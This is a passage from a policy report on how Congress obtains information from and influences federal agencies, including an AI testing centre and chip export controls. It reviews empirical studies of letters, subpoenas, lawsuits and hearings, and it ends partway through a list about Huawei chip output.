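Publicised complaints like this one, or the Democrats' complaints about the White House's unpublished AI framework, are not a fair sample of all letters. An office has more reason to issue a press release about a letter that an agency ignored than about one that received a prompt and helpful reply. Even if an agency answered 950 letters out of 1,000, the other 50 could still produce many angry statements. Some offices also send their letters to journalists to get attention, and an agency may answer those more guardedly.

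Lofgren's claim is stronger than most because it covers all her oversight requests to Commerce over almost two years. If it is accurate, Commerce formally answered none of them. The claim is not evidence of how Commerce treats the committee's Republican chair.

### Whether powerful members get better service

Lowande's *Politicization and Responsiveness in Executive Agencies* (2019) gives the deterrence view some support. It covers more than 24,000 requests to 13 agencies between 2007 and 2014, and finds that agencies prioritised policy requests from members of the majority party. But when presidents placed more political appointees in an agency, it favoured members of their own party and became less responsive overall.

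Republicans held both the presidency and the House majority throughout 2026, so both effects would have put a Democrat like Lofgren at a disadvantage. That fits her account of Commerce. But the study measured ordinary differences in priority, and its findings alone would not predict two years of silence.

Findings from other studies differ on whether power helps legislators get what they request. Judge-Lord and colleagues describe research on the Federal Aviation Administration in which senior members were more likely to get what they asked for, but members of the committee that wrote the agency's laws were less likely to. The researchers thought the agency might be punishing the committee for recent budget cuts, which would be the opposite of what the deterrence view predicts. In another study, legislators' requests influenced decisions at the Labor Department, but a seat on the department's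 oversight committee made no difference.

Kinnard (2026) looked at comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, about rules it proposed between 2010 and 2022. Kinnard checked which comments the commission cited in its final rules. It cited comments from chairs and majority members no more often than those from other members, but it cited higher-quality comments more often. A citation shows that the commission's staff dealt with a comment, though they may have cited it only to reject it.

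These studies suggest that power helps a member get attention at some agencies but not at others. None measures how much an agency reveals when it would rather keep something private, which is what matters most for overseeing an AI regulator.

### Whether letters change decisions

The clearest evidence that a letter can change what an agency does comes from veterans' benefits. *Congressional Intervention in Agency Adjudication* (Gailmard, Ho and Krass 2025) studies the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals from veterans who dispute a decision on their benefits. The data cover almost two million appeals filed between 2003 and 2017, including 45,266 that members of Congress inquired about.

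The board must normally hear appeals in order. It can move one forward for a good reason, such as the veteran being seriously ill, in severe financial difficulty, or 75 or older. It moved forward nearly 25 per cent of the appeals with a congressional inquiry and about 3.8 per cent of the others.

Most of that gap may reflect which veterans contact Congress, and when, rather than any effect of the inquiries. Veterans tend to ask for help after a long wait, and on average the first inquiry arrived almost four years after the appeal began. Older and sicker veterans may also be more likely both to contact Congress and to qualify for faster handling of their appeals.

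To make a fairer comparison, Gailmard and colleagues matched appeals that had an inquiry with similar ones that did not, producing 5,245 pairs. The two veterans in a pair had the same age, sex, period of service and type of representative, among other things. They had filed within a month of each other, and the appeal without an inquiry was still undecided when the inquiry about the other arrived.

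| Outcome | With an inquiry | Without an inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| The board moved the appeal forward | 12.4% | 6.6% |
| The board granted at least one claim | 27.1% | 23.8% |
| The board granted at least one claim or sent it back for more work | 68.6% | 63.2% |

Appeals with an inquiry also reached a final decision about 158 days sooner. An inquiry seemed to help a little more if it came from a district whose representative sat on the House Veterans' Affairs Committee. The board moved forward 15.1 per cent of those appeals, compared with 12 per cent of other appeals with an inquiry.

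A letter may alert the board to a fact it had missed, such as the veteran's age. But inquiries also made a difference when the file listed none of the standard reasons for faster treatment, so new information cannot be the whole explanation. A board employee told the researchers that an inquiry makes staff look for the case, and that they sometimes find it stuck in the wrong office.

The pairs could still differ in ways the data do not show. Congressional offices may choose to help veterans with stronger cases. The researchers could not observe that choice, although they give reasons for thinking it does not explain the results. Moving one veteran's appeal forward also makes the others wait slightly longer, because the board has a limited number of judges.

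Letters about proposed rules are more like AI oversight, but there is less evidence that they work. Lowande and a colleague studied members' comments on 35 rules that the Environmental Protection Agency proposed between 2007 and 2017. Brookings' *Member comments* reports that the average member had a 5 per cent chance of sending a substantive comment on any one rule. The chance of a procedural request, such as a demand for more hearings or evidence, was below 1 per cent.

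Political disagreement mattered here, unlike in Lowande's study of general correspondence. Members most opposed to a proposal were three percentage points more likely to write than those who supported it, a large difference given that the average rate was only 5 per cent. They were also more likely to ask for extra time or analysis, possibly to delay the rule. Members with experienced staff wrote more often, but only if they disagreed with the proposal.

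The study examined who wrote to the agency and did not test whether the agency changed its rules. Brookings warns that the comments may come too late to have much effect, because the agency has already put a lot of work into its draft and may not want to rewrite it. Contacting officials earlier might work better, but a member would first have to know the officials were preparing a rule.

A member of Congress could also comment on NIST's draft guidance on AI testing. Kinnard's findings suggest that a well-argued comment might get a proper response even if the member has little power over the office that receives it.

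### Why test results are harder to get than a faster appeal

Suppose a senator writes one letter asking the veterans' board about a constituent's appeal and another asking CAISSI for its test results on an unreleased AI model.

The board already has the veteran's file and the power to move the case forward. Moving it takes little effort, and the veterans who wait longer as a result will probably never know. CAISSI, by contrast, would have to hand over information that a company supplied under a voluntary agreement, and some of it might be classified. If the company thought the results would reach Congress and then the press, it might show CAISSI less next time. Officials might also want to hide that a test went badly or that they never ran it.

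The senator can easily tell whether the first letter worked, because the constituent gets a decision. The agency might answer the second letter with a two-page summary that leaves out the most worrying result. The senator would need the original test records, or someone who had seen them, to notice the omission.

Congress also learns very little from speeding up an appeal. The senator can help one veteran without learning why thousands of others are waiting. Gailmard and colleagues found little connection between these inquiries and members' work on legislation, and they recommend that agencies treat each inquiry as a possible sign of a wider problem. For instance, if several letters concern veterans over 75 whose cases the board should have moved forward, the board should improve how it identifies those veterans.

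The closest AI equivalent of a veteran's appeal is a company's pending application, such as a chipmaker's for an export licence or a manufacturer's for FDA approval of software that reads scans. A letter from the company's senator could plausibly speed up either decision, since the agency has the application and the company can tell the senator what happened. But hurrying an export licence might leave the export control bureau less time to check who is buying the chips.

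## What a legislature can do when an agency does not answer

A congressional committee that gets no answer from an agency can issue a subpoena, ask its chamber to hold the responsible official in contempt, or go to court. Contempt needs a majority of the whole House or Senate, and a prosecutor who works for the president then decides whether to act on it.

### From a letter to a subpoena

Agencies usually supply what members ask for, so most disputes never get this far. Rapallo (2026), in *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress*, points out that even a committee chair's letter has no legal force until a subpoena follows. Rapallo, a Georgetown law professor who used to run the Democratic staff of the House Oversight Committee, wrote the article partly as advice to members in the minority.

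Committees traditionally voted on each subpoena. In the 1990s, House Republicans gave the Oversight Committee's chair the power to issue subpoenas without a vote. Dan Burton, who then held the post, issued more than 1,000, overwhelmingly aimed at Democratic officials. Other committees later adopted the same rule, and many chairs now have this power.

The usual obstacle is a majority that does not want to ask. In July 2018 Elijah Cummings, the Oversight Committee's ranking member, persuaded the Republican Mark Meadows to co-sign a letter about immigrant children whom the government had separated from their families. The administration refused to provide the records, and Meadows would not support a subpoena. Cummings got the records the following year, after an election made him chair and he could issue subpoenas himself.

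The minority party can occasionally get a subpoena without first winning a majority. House rules let any committee member propose one during a hearing. In 2004 Henry Waxman, a Democrat, did so at a hearing on Iraqi oil money that several Republicans had missed, and the chair agreed to issue it. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held the documents, had already said it would hand them over if subpoenaed. An AI developer worried about breaking a confidentiality agreement might also prefer a subpoena to a voluntary request.

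In July 2025 a House subcommittee voted 8 to 2, against its chair's wishes, to subpoena the Justice Department's file on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A month earlier, Democrats had proposed a subpoena for Elon Musk at a House hearing on AI in government, and Republicans had to delay the hearing while they gathered enough members to vote the subpoena down. Senate chairs can more easily block such a vote, as one did in March 2025 when Senate Democrats tried to subpoena Musk.

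### Why criminal contempt depends on the Justice Department

If an official defies a subpoena, the committee can ask the full House or Senate to hold the official in contempt of Congress, a crime. Under the statute, the US Attorney for the District of Columbia "shall" then take the case to a grand jury. But US Attorneys work for the Justice Department, which maintains that its prosecutors may still decline to bring a case. This leaves the decision to a department that reports to the president, even though the official may have defied the subpoena on the president's orders.

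In June 2024 the House held Attorney General Merrick Garland in contempt for withholding a recording of President Biden's interview with a special counsel. Two days later his own Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute him. Biden had formally claimed a right to keep the recording secret, and the department said it had long declined to prosecute officials who withhold information under such a claim.

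Each chamber can also order its own officers to arrest someone who defies it, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

### Suing for the information

The House or Senate can bring a civil lawsuit, which doesn't require a prosecutor, and ask a judge to order the official to comply. The majority party generally has to support the suit. A statute lets the Senate bring such cases, but it excludes disputes about governmental privilege, so it is more useful against a company than against an agency.

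The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and sued that August. A year later the full federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the committee could sue, but the two sides kept litigating other points. McGahn answered the committee's questions in June 2021, more than two years after the subpoena, because the committee had reached an agreement with the new Biden administration.

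### The executive branch's reasons for refusing

Presidents claim executive privilege, a right to withhold some information from Congress and the courts. They argue that advisers will be less candid if they expect Congress to read their advice, and that disclosure can damage national security or criminal investigations. In 1974 the Supreme Court accepted that the privilege exists but still ordered President Nixon to hand over the Watergate tapes for a criminal trial.

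The national security argument would apply to some of CAISSI's test results, but it better supports briefing a committee in private than telling the committee nothing.

Congress may investigate only for a legitimate legislative purpose, although an inquiry need not concern a particular bill. In 1977 the appeals court in Washington told Congress and the executive branch to seek a compromise that considers the needs of each. An agency might, for example, offer a briefing or a document with some names removed. These negotiations can protect real secrets, but an agency can also use them to delay.

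The executive branch objects on practical grounds that answering requests from all 535 individual members of Congress could get in the way of its other work. The Justice Department's May 2017 opinion denied that individual members have oversight authority of their own, largely because they cannot enforce their requests. Rapallo replies that a chair's letter is not enforceable either. He is right about the law, but an agency still has good reason to answer the chair first.

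The 2017 opinion also left out *Murphy v. Department of the Army*, a 1979 case in which the appeals court wrote that every member of Congress is "entitled to request such information" as the job requires. But the Army had voluntarily given a congressman a memo, so the judges did not have to decide what happens when an agency refuses.

Since revising its opinion in 2019, the Justice Department has accepted that individual members may seek information as part of their constitutional role, but it denies that a court can make an agency negotiate with them. Ranking members therefore still have no right to a reply.

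### The 1928 law and *Maloney v. Murphy*

A 1928 law appears to give small groups of members of Congress a right to information from federal agencies. If any seven members of the House Oversight Committee ask an agency for information on a matter within the committee's jurisdiction, the agency "shall submit" it. Five members of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee can do the same. The law does not require the chair to be one of them.

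Agencies have sometimes complied with such requests. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, answered one about its lease of the Old Post Office in Washington to Donald Trump, who had turned the building into a hotel. After Trump became president, Democrats asked why GSA was not enforcing a clause that barred elected officials from the lease. In July 2017 GSA refused to provide the information and enclosed the Justice Department's opinion, and seventeen members of Congress sued.

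In *Maloney v. Murphy* (2020), a panel of the appeals court held that the members had standing, meaning they had suffered the kind of personal injury that lets someone sue. The judges compared them to people who were wrongly
denied information they had requested from an agency under the Freedom of Information Act.

When the full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear *Maloney v. Carnahan* in 2022, Judge Neomi Rao and three colleagues dissented. Rao argued that the power to investigate belongs to Congress as an institution, so its members cannot treat an agency's refusal to answer as an injury to themselves. If they could, she wrote, even a single member could sue, and judges would have to settle everyday disputes that Congress and the executive branch had nearly always resolved without the courts.

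Judge Patricia Millett answered that the law had been in force since 1928 without causing a flood of litigation, "or even a puddle". Members of Congress can already sue for records under the Freedom of Information Act, as anyone can. This is a good answer to the fear of endless lawsuits, but it does not settle whether Congress may give a few of its members a special right to executive branch information. Millett stressed that the court had not decided that question. The court also had not decided whether the 1928 law allows members to sue at all.

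The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. By then, the Biden administration had released most of the records, and the Democrats withdrew their suit in June 2023. The Supreme Court then vacated the appeals court's decision, which removed it as a binding precedent. The investigation and lawsuit had lasted seven years, by Rapallo's count, without settling whether members could enforce the law.

The 1928 law abolished 128 reports that agencies used to send to Congress, and the Trump administration had also argued that members could request only the kind of information those reports had contained. The appeals court did not rule on this argument. If it is correct, the law would be of little use for getting information about AI.

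House Republicans also weakened the law in 2023 by adopting a rule that requires the committee's chair to be one of the seven members making a request. Rapallo doubts that one chamber can change a statute by adopting a rule, but no court has decided the question. The Senate has no such rule, and in July 2025 Democrats on its committee used the law to demand records about Epstein. Five senators could also use it to demand CAISSI's test results. If the Commerce Department refused, the senators would have to argue most of the issues in *Maloney v. Murphy* again.

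House members can also file a resolution of inquiry, which asks the president or an agency for information. If a committee ignores it for 14 legislative days, the resolution's supporters can force a vote of the whole House. Democrats filed several in early 2025, including one on the use of AI by Musk's government efficiency team. On 29 April the Republican majority voted to stop counting legislative days for this purpose, and it later extended the freeze through the rest of that Congress. Democrats had also limited these resolutions when they controlled the House under Biden. Even when the House approves a resolution, it receives information only about 30 per cent of the time.

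### Pressure that needs no court

A senator can place a hold on a nominee, warning that they will object to a quick vote. The majority can still confirm the nominee, but this takes more of the Senate's time.

Grassley fought the 2017 opinion by placing a hold on the nomination of Steven Engel, Trump's choice to lead the office that had written it. Engel conceded in writing that the office should have dealt with *Murphy* and that individual members are authorised to seek information. On 20 July, six weeks after Grassley's letter to Trump, the White House wrote that the opinion was not administration policy and promised its "best efforts" to answer members of either party. Grassley then lifted the hold.

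Grassley's approach was far quicker than suing, but he had unusual leverage as a Republican who chaired the committee handling the nomination. He also got only a promise about future letters, not documents. Lofgren's complaint that Commerce had not formally replied for nearly two years suggests that such a promise may not last.

Congress can also attach conditions to an agency's money. The Congressional Research Service counts the yearly spending process among Congress's most effective forms of oversight. A spending law could hold back part of the budget of the Commerce Secretary's office until the department delivers CAISI's test results. That would put pressure on the officials who decide whether to answer, without reducing the centre's testing. The president would have to sign the law, but presidents need spending bills to keep the government running.

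Agencies do not always obey funding conditions. Since 2019, Congress has barred the Department of Homeland Security from using its funds to keep members out of immigration detention centres or require notice of their visits. The department complied for years, then began demanding seven days' notice in June 2025. Twelve members sued, although the condition was supposed to avoid a court case.

Appropriations committees put instructions in the reports accompanying their spending bills, such as an order to brief the committee by a certain date. These instructions are not law, but an agency that ignores them must ask the same committee for money the next year. The committee can also use a report to order a GAO review, which then gets the same priority as a review required by statute.

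### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 of the 435 House seats. When the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, they will take over the committee chairs and the power to issue subpoenas.

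Several ranking members moved early to have records preserved. On 12 November Lofgren told more than 30 agencies, companies and individuals to preserve theirs, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight* (2026). The same day, Ron Wyden and Richard Neal wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick about export licences for the chipmaker Nvidia, in a letter released by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). They alleged that Commerce had approved sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies with government and military ties without properly checking the buyers. They asked Lutnick to keep all related records and reminded him that destroying evidence can be a crime.

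The White House counsel, Will Scharf, replied to the ranking members that officials did not have to honour such letters because Democrats would hold no power until January (Gooding, *White House Rebuffs Robert Garcia, Democrats' Demands for Trump Circle Oversight*). This is a weak argument for destroying records, because the Federal Records Act, which Lofgren cited, obliges agencies to protect them whether or not a member of Congress writes. But the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute an official who broke the criminal laws that Wyden and Neal cited, as it does with contempt.

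The administration has also threatened lawmakers who request information. On 9 November Scharf warned Robert Garcia, who is expected to lead the House Oversight Committee, that threats of oversight could become criminal, according to ABC News' *Top White House lawyer warns Democrats* (2026). News From The States' *Democrats plan investigations of Trump* (2026) describes letters in which the Justice Department raised the possibility of prosecuting lawmakers and questioned whether their inquiries had a legitimate legislative purpose. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for their legislative work, so such cases would probably be hard to win, but the threats might still make some members more cautious.

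The table shows which committees could take over some of the main AI and chip requests, assuming that the current subpoena rules continue.

| Request in 2026 | Who made it | Committee | How it could issue a subpoena in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to oversight letters from Commerce, which runs CAISSI | Lofgren | House Science | Probably the chair alone |
| Records on Nvidia's export licences | Neal and Wyden | House Ways and Means; Senate Finance | Probably the chair alone in the House; a committee vote or the ranking member's consent in the Senate |
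| Better enforcement of export controls | Cantwell | Senate Commerce | A committee vote or the ranking member's consent |
| Sworn testimony from Lutnick about Nvidia | Senator Andy Kim | Senate Banking | A committee vote or the ranking member's consent |

Democrats will have a majority on each committee, so they should have the votes to issue subpoenas. The new chairs, who will usually be the former ranking members, must decide which requests from the old letters to pursue with subpoenas.

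Congress will probably investigate export controls first. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) records promises from Democratic leaders to investigate Nvidia and Commerce. Several Republicans have also demanded to know which officials supported the return of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November. With support from both parties, a committee could use spending bills and nominations as well as subpoenas. CAISSI's tests have attracted less attention, and none of the requests in the table is specifically for them.

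If Commerce fought a January 2027 subpoena for as long as the McGahn dispute lasted, the committee would get its answer in about February 2029. By then, that Congress and Trump's term would both have ended, and any House subpoena issued during that Congress would have expired.

A committee chair who wanted test results sooner might do better to ask the AI developers, which cannot claim executive privilege for their own records. In an earlier two-year investigation of drug prices, the House Oversight Committee collected 1.5 million pages of private documents without issuing a subpoena. But developers could supply only what they know about their own models and what CAISI has told them. The committee would still need the Commerce Department to provide CAISI's internal records, including those about any tests it decided not to run.

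## What hearings reveal and what they change

An agency can leave a letter unanswered for months, but an official at a hearing has to say something when a member of Congress asks a question. Most research on congressional oversight is about hearings, partly because hearings produce transcripts and witness lists that researchers can count. Far fewer researchers have checked whether officials reveal anything useful or whether agencies behave differently afterwards.

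### What officials reveal under questioning

In *Information and Confrontation in Legislative Oversight*, Eldes, Fong and Lowande tested the common complaint that members use hearings to scold witnesses for the cameras and learn very little. They had congressional staff judge exchanges between legislators and witnesses, then combined the judgments to measure separately how much information an exchange revealed and how confrontational it was. An exchange could therefore score high on both, for instance if an angry member forced an official to admit that a test never took place.

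Members of the president's party were less confrontational than other members, but their questions drew the same amount of information. This suggests that hostility did not stop officials from giving facts.

This comparison is between groups of members, so it cannot show how a witness would have answered the same question asked in a friendlier tone. Members of the other party may ask better questions because they are looking for faults, which could offset any information lost through hostility. Staff might also rate an exchange as informative when the official only repeated something from the agency's annual report. The finding is good evidence that confrontation does not make a hearing useless, but it does not show how often hearings produce facts that legislators could not have found in public sources.

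A hearing also reveals less about an agency if nobody from the agency testifies. In *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*, Reynolds and Maehr (2023) counted 405 House hearings on the executive branch in 2019 and 2020, when Democrats controlled the House and Trump was president, and 323 in the next two years, when Democrats held both the House and the presidency. But federal agencies supplied only 43 per cent of the witnesses in the first period, and 51 per cent in the second. Several Trump officials had refused to appear, and committees may also have preferred to hear from other people.

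From January 2027 a Democratic House will face Trump again. If the pattern repeats, Congress will hold more hearings on agencies such as CAISI and hear from a smaller share of the officials who run them. Academics and company executives can criticise CAISI's work, but most have not seen its records.

### Whether problems come back after a hearing

Feinstein tested whether agencies are less likely to repeat a mistake if Congress holds a hearing about it. The study covers 14,431 "infractions", or criticisms of an agency that could plausibly have led to a hearing, between 1991 and 2012. More than four-fifths came from inspectors general. The rest came from GAO's lists of management problems and from editorials in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*.

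For each infraction, Feinstein checked whether Congress held a hearing on the same agency and subject within 12 months. He then checked whether the same agency and subject came up again in those sources 13 to 24 months after the first mention.

One of his examples concerns the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which now deals with defects in driving software. After Firestone tyre failures caused more than 100 deaths, Congress passed a law in 2000 requiring the agency to build a database of accident claims by mid-2002. In January 2002 the Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the agency's progress, and a House subcommittee held a hearing the next month.

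| Problem in the inspector general's report | Did members criticise it at the hearing? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| The agency had not built the database | Yes | It finished the first phase later that year |
| It had not issued a rule on tyre pressure warnings | Yes | A court struck down its rule in 2003, and it had no replacement by September 2004 |
| Its analysts did not check each other's decisions about recalls | No | It fixed the problem anyway |
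| It had overspent on carrying out the law | No, and one member said it was spending too little | The overspending continued |

The agency fixed one of the two problems that members raised and one of the two that they ignored. This comparison alone would suggest that the hearing made no difference, but the four problems were not equally hard to fix. The agency had only eight analysts, so having them check each other's work was easy, while the tyre rule involved technical questions and would cost carmakers money.

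To make a fairer comparison, Feinstein matched each of the 5,202 infractions that drew a hearing with a similar one that did not. Both had to fall under the same one of 42 subjects and come from the same two-year Congress. A computer program then looked for the closest match on nine other factors, including how often the sources had criticised the agency over the problem, whether the agency was mainly a regulator, and how far the political views of the agency, the committee and the House differed.

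Infractions without a hearing had a 40.9 per cent chance of recurring the next year, compared with 33.3 per cent for those with a hearing. Feinstein reports this gap of 7.6 percentage points as an 18.5 per cent reduction, relative to the higher rate. Applied to 5,202 infractions over 22 years, the two rates imply about 18 fewer repeated problems a year, not the 47 that Feinstein gives.

Matching can only balance the factors a researcher has measured. Feinstein concedes that he could not measure how much an infraction mattered to donors and interest groups, or whether it was some legislator's pet cause. Suppose manufacturers campaign against an agency that is slow to approve their products. The campaign might persuade a committee to hold a hearing and also persuade the agency to work faster, and the study would then attribute the campaign's effect to the hearing. A committee might also choose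 a problem that the agency is about to fix, so that its members can claim a victory. If committees mostly choose stubborn problems, however, the study could understate the effect of hearings.

The study also counts mentions of problems, so an infraction disappears from the data if the inspector general moves on to another subject, even if the agency has done nothing to fix it. Because the 42 subjects are broad, an agency that fixes one bad contract and signs another can look as if it never improved.

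Feinstein separately analysed the most politically contentious infractions, such as claims that an agency was too harsh or too lenient with the companies it regulates. The estimated reduction for these was 14.6 per cent, but the margin of error included zero. Most disputes about AI regulation would fall into this group, so the study's main result is less certain for them.

### A problem that both parties want to solve

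Ban and Hill avoided some of these difficulties by studying a single problem, improper payments, which both parties want to reduce. Researchers can divide an agency's improper payments by its total payments and compare the resulting rate across years and between agencies as different as the Treasury and the Department of Labor. The subject also attracts little publicity, so members have less reason to hold a hearing just to embarrass the other side.

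Legislators can make quite specific demands at the hearings. In 2016 Mark Meadows, who then chaired a House subcommittee, told the health department that he wanted to know exactly what it would do differently before its next annual figures came out. The ranking member, Gerald Connolly, backed him. A committee's chief oversight counsel later told Ban and Hill that "when we yell at the [agency], it actually does matter".

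Ban and Hill collected improper payment rates for fiscal years 2000 to 2021, though many agencies started reporting later than 2000. They then noted which agencies had sent a witness to a hearing on the subject, and when. Their main equation is:

rate(i,t) = α(i) + δ(t) + β × hearing(i,t) + γ × years since last hearing(i,t) + ε(i,t)

Here i is the agency and t is the year. The term α(i) accounts for each agency's usual rate, so the equation does not directly compare the Treasury, at around 20 per cent, with the federal personnel office, at under 1 per cent. The term δ(t) accounts for anything that affects every agency in a given year, such as a new law or a recession. The hearing variable is 1 in a year when someone from the agency testified about improper payments and 0 otherwise, so β measures the change in the year of the hearing itself. The last term, ε, is the variation that the other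 terms do not explain.

The most important number is γ, the change in the rate with each year after a hearing. Ban and Hill expected any improvement to be gradual because an agency has to train staff, change its software and teach outside suppliers to fill in forms correctly. They found that γ was about −0.1 percentage points for agencies and about −0.17 for individual programmes within agencies.

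This is an effect of hearings only if rates at the agencies that testified had been changing in the same way beforehand as rates at those that did not. Ban and Hill found no sign that earlier changes in an agency's rate predicted a hearing. An agency also measures its errors by checking a sample of the previous year's payments, so committees learn the figures late and have a harder time picking agencies whose rates are about to fall.

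The estimated rate rose by about 0.6 points for agencies in the year of the hearing, although that estimate is very uncertain. Ban and Hill think this happened because the agencies were looking harder for errors. If an agency used to find four bad payments in a sample of 100, and more careful checking finds five, its reported rate rises even though its payments are no less accurate than before. A more flexible version of the analysis fits this explanation. Rates were higher in the year of the hearing and the year after it than in the year before, and then declined in years two, three and four.

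### How large is the improvement?

Ban and Hill use a road-building programme to express these percentages in dollars. In 2021 the Federal Highway Administration's planning and construction programme paid out $49 billion, of which $697 million, or 1.41 per cent, was improper. They round the programme-level effect up to 0.2 percentage points, a reduction of about $99 million that would leave $598 million in improper payments. The unrounded effect of 0.17 points would save about $83 million.

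They regard this as a small effect, but its relative size depends on a programme's initial rate of improper payments. A saving of $99 million is about a seventh of the highway programme's improper payments. The average rate across the programmes was 5.9 per cent in 2021, and a fall of 0.17 points from there would cut improper payments by only about 3 per cent. The government-wide average was lower in 2005, at 4 per cent, before most of the hearings and laws on the subject, but the set of programmes reporting figures has changed since then, so the two averages are not strictly comparable.

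The size of the effect also depends on the method. When Ban and Hill tested for a single drop after a hearing instead of a gradual decline, rates averaged 1.5 points lower across all the following years. A gradual decline of 0.1 points a year would take 15 years to reach that size. White House budget officials once called a one-point fall in improper unemployment payments a "success story", so a 1.5-point fall would be a considerable achievement.

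Ban and Hill found no substantial effect with a third method. Their main equation can compare an agency that has just had a hearing with others that had theirs some years ago and may still be improving, which can distort the result. They therefore tried an estimator that doesn't use agencies that have already had a hearing as comparisons. The new estimates had such large margins of error that they neither confirm nor rule out a modest improvement.

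Hearings probably reduce improper payments, since two of the three methods suggest this and the committee staff who run hearings agree. But the exact figures of 0.1 and 0.17 are not reliable. Ban and Hill found no clear pattern of longer hearings or more agency witnesses producing better results, so giving a subject more hearing time may not help much.

### From payments to AI

Payments are in some ways an easy case for Congress because everyone agrees on the goal, so an agency gets the same message from both parties. Members disagree about AI regulation, and an official who testifies may hear one member demand stricter testing and the next complain that testing slows American companies down. The official can then follow whichever instruction suits the agency.

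AI regulators also lack a common measure like the improper payment rate. Nobody can calculate what share of dangerous abilities CAISSI missed last year, because nobody has a full list of those it should have found. A committee will therefore struggle to tell, a year after a hearing, whether testing has improved. Both differences suggest that hearings would change the conduct of AI regulators less than they change payment systems.

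But a committee may only want CAISSI to hand over a document, which is much easier than reforming a payment system. The health department told Congress that its reforms could take years to show results, and many of them depended on hospitals and other suppliers. A CAISSI official can release a list of completed tests within days if their department's lawyers agree. The slow improvement in payment rates is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a hearing could produce a missing report, though it is a somewhat better guide to how quickly a hearing could make the centre's tests more thorough.

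Congress also had different needs in the two cases. It already knew a great deal about improper payments because the law required agencies to publish their rates, and its hearings were mainly meant to make officials try harder. With AI, Congress often lacks basic facts, so a hearing that only established which models CAISSI had and had not tested would still be useful.

A temporary rise like the one in payment errors could also happen in AI. If CAISSI reported more dangerous abilities in the year after a hearing, members might conclude that its work was getting worse or that AI models were becoming more dangerous, when the centre might only have started testing more carefully. A committee that punished the centre for the higher number would give it a reason to test less carefully next time.

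### What hearings cost

An agency's managers have to put aside other work to prepare for a hearing, and their staff help write testimony and collect figures. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security have described congressional oversight as the most burdensome part of working there. CAISSI is a small office, so the people who brief its director for a hearing may well have to stop testing models to do it.

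Hostile hearings can also hurt morale. Across 82 federal agencies between 1999 and 2011, employees' job satisfaction and sense of control over their work tended to fall after years with more oversight hearings, though their sense of control tended to rise when the hearings were very friendly. The harm from any one hearing was slight. An agency would have to face around 80 fairly negative hearings in a year for its control score to fall by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, and few agencies face that many. Unhappy staff also do not necessarily do worse work. Still, a small testing centre competes with AI companies for the same engineers and may find it hard to replace anyone who leaves.

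Committees also need staff to oversee an agency. Someone has to read the agency's reports, find witnesses and draft questions that an official cannot easily dodge, and members rarely have time to do this themselves. Committees generally hold more oversight hearings when the president belongs to the other party, but Reynolds and Maehr cite research showing that this difference disappears in committees with few staff. Members of these committees may want to investigate the president's agencies but lack the staff to do it.

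The House committee on the attack of 6 January 2021 shows how much a well-funded investigation can produce. It reported spending about $11.8 million in 2022, against an average of $8.3 million for the other House committees, and had only one subject to investigate. It published 271 interview transcripts and more than 400 documents. A standing committee that spent a similar amount on AI would still have to write laws and oversee its other agencies. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, for instance, oversees the FTC, the FDA and the highway safety agency, which are three of the five AI bodies.

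Senate committees also have to consider the president's nominees. Reynolds and Maehr found that in more than 80% of months in 2021 and 2022, a larger share of Senate hearings dealt with nominations than with oversight of the executive branch. Those were the first two years of a new presidency, when the most posts need filling, so Senate committees should have more time for oversight in 2027.

### Whether more committees help

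Feinstein recommends that Congress try to increase oversight by letting several committees watch the same agency. A committee can hold a hearing, but only the full Congress can pass a law to punish the agency. He argues that a committee whose views differ from those of the full House may keep quiet about a problem, because a hearing could prompt the House to pass a law the committee dislikes. A second committee with views closer to the House's can hold the hearing instead.

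Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014), in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, give a reason to doubt this advice. They asked nearly 2,000 federal executives in 128 agencies and bureaus to rate the influence of Congress and the White House on their agency's policies, from 0 (none) to 4 (a great deal), and to say how many congressional committees actively oversaw the agency. Executives who reported more committees rated Congress's influence lower relative to the White House's. The relationship remained after the researchers allowed for the complexity of the agency's work and its importance to the president's agenda.

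CSDI's *The Irony of Congressional Oversight* (2014), a summary from a Vanderbilt University research centre, offers two explanations. Committees need time to share information and agree on what to do, while a president can just give an order. Committees may also want different things, which leaves the agency without a clear instruction from Congress. Clinton (2013) adds that some committees may do less because they expect others to do the work. The summary's main example is the Department of Homeland Security, which answered to 108 committees and subcommittees even though the 9/11 Commission had urged Congress to create a single main point of oversight.

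The survey measured what executives believed about influence, and in an average agency only about 30 per cent of those contacted replied. An executive who spends much of the year dealing with committees might underrate their influence out of irritation. Feinstein's recommendation has less direct support. He found that committees hold more hearings when their views are close to those of the House, and inferred that overlapping committees would fill the gaps, but he did not compare agencies with many overseers to agencies with few.

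Both arguments could be right, because they concern different results. Extra committees may produce more hearings while making it harder for Congress to agree on what it wants. That disagreement would be a serious problem if Congress were deciding how strictly the Commerce Department should control chip exports. It would matter less if Congress only wanted to learn how many licences the department had granted, because one determined committee could get the number and the others could read it in the transcript.

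Members of at least five committees sent the Commerce Department requests or demands about AI, chips or oversight in general during 2026. Having that many committees involved probably helps them find out facts, but it is more likely to be a weakness when they try to change the department's policy.

### An export control official testifies about Huawei

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security, testified to a subcommittee of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. American export controls are meant to keep advanced AI chips from China, and members wanted to know how many chips China could make for itself. Kessler gave them two pieces of information that the bureau does not appear to have published before:

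- The bureau expected the Chinese company Huawei to be able to make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025.
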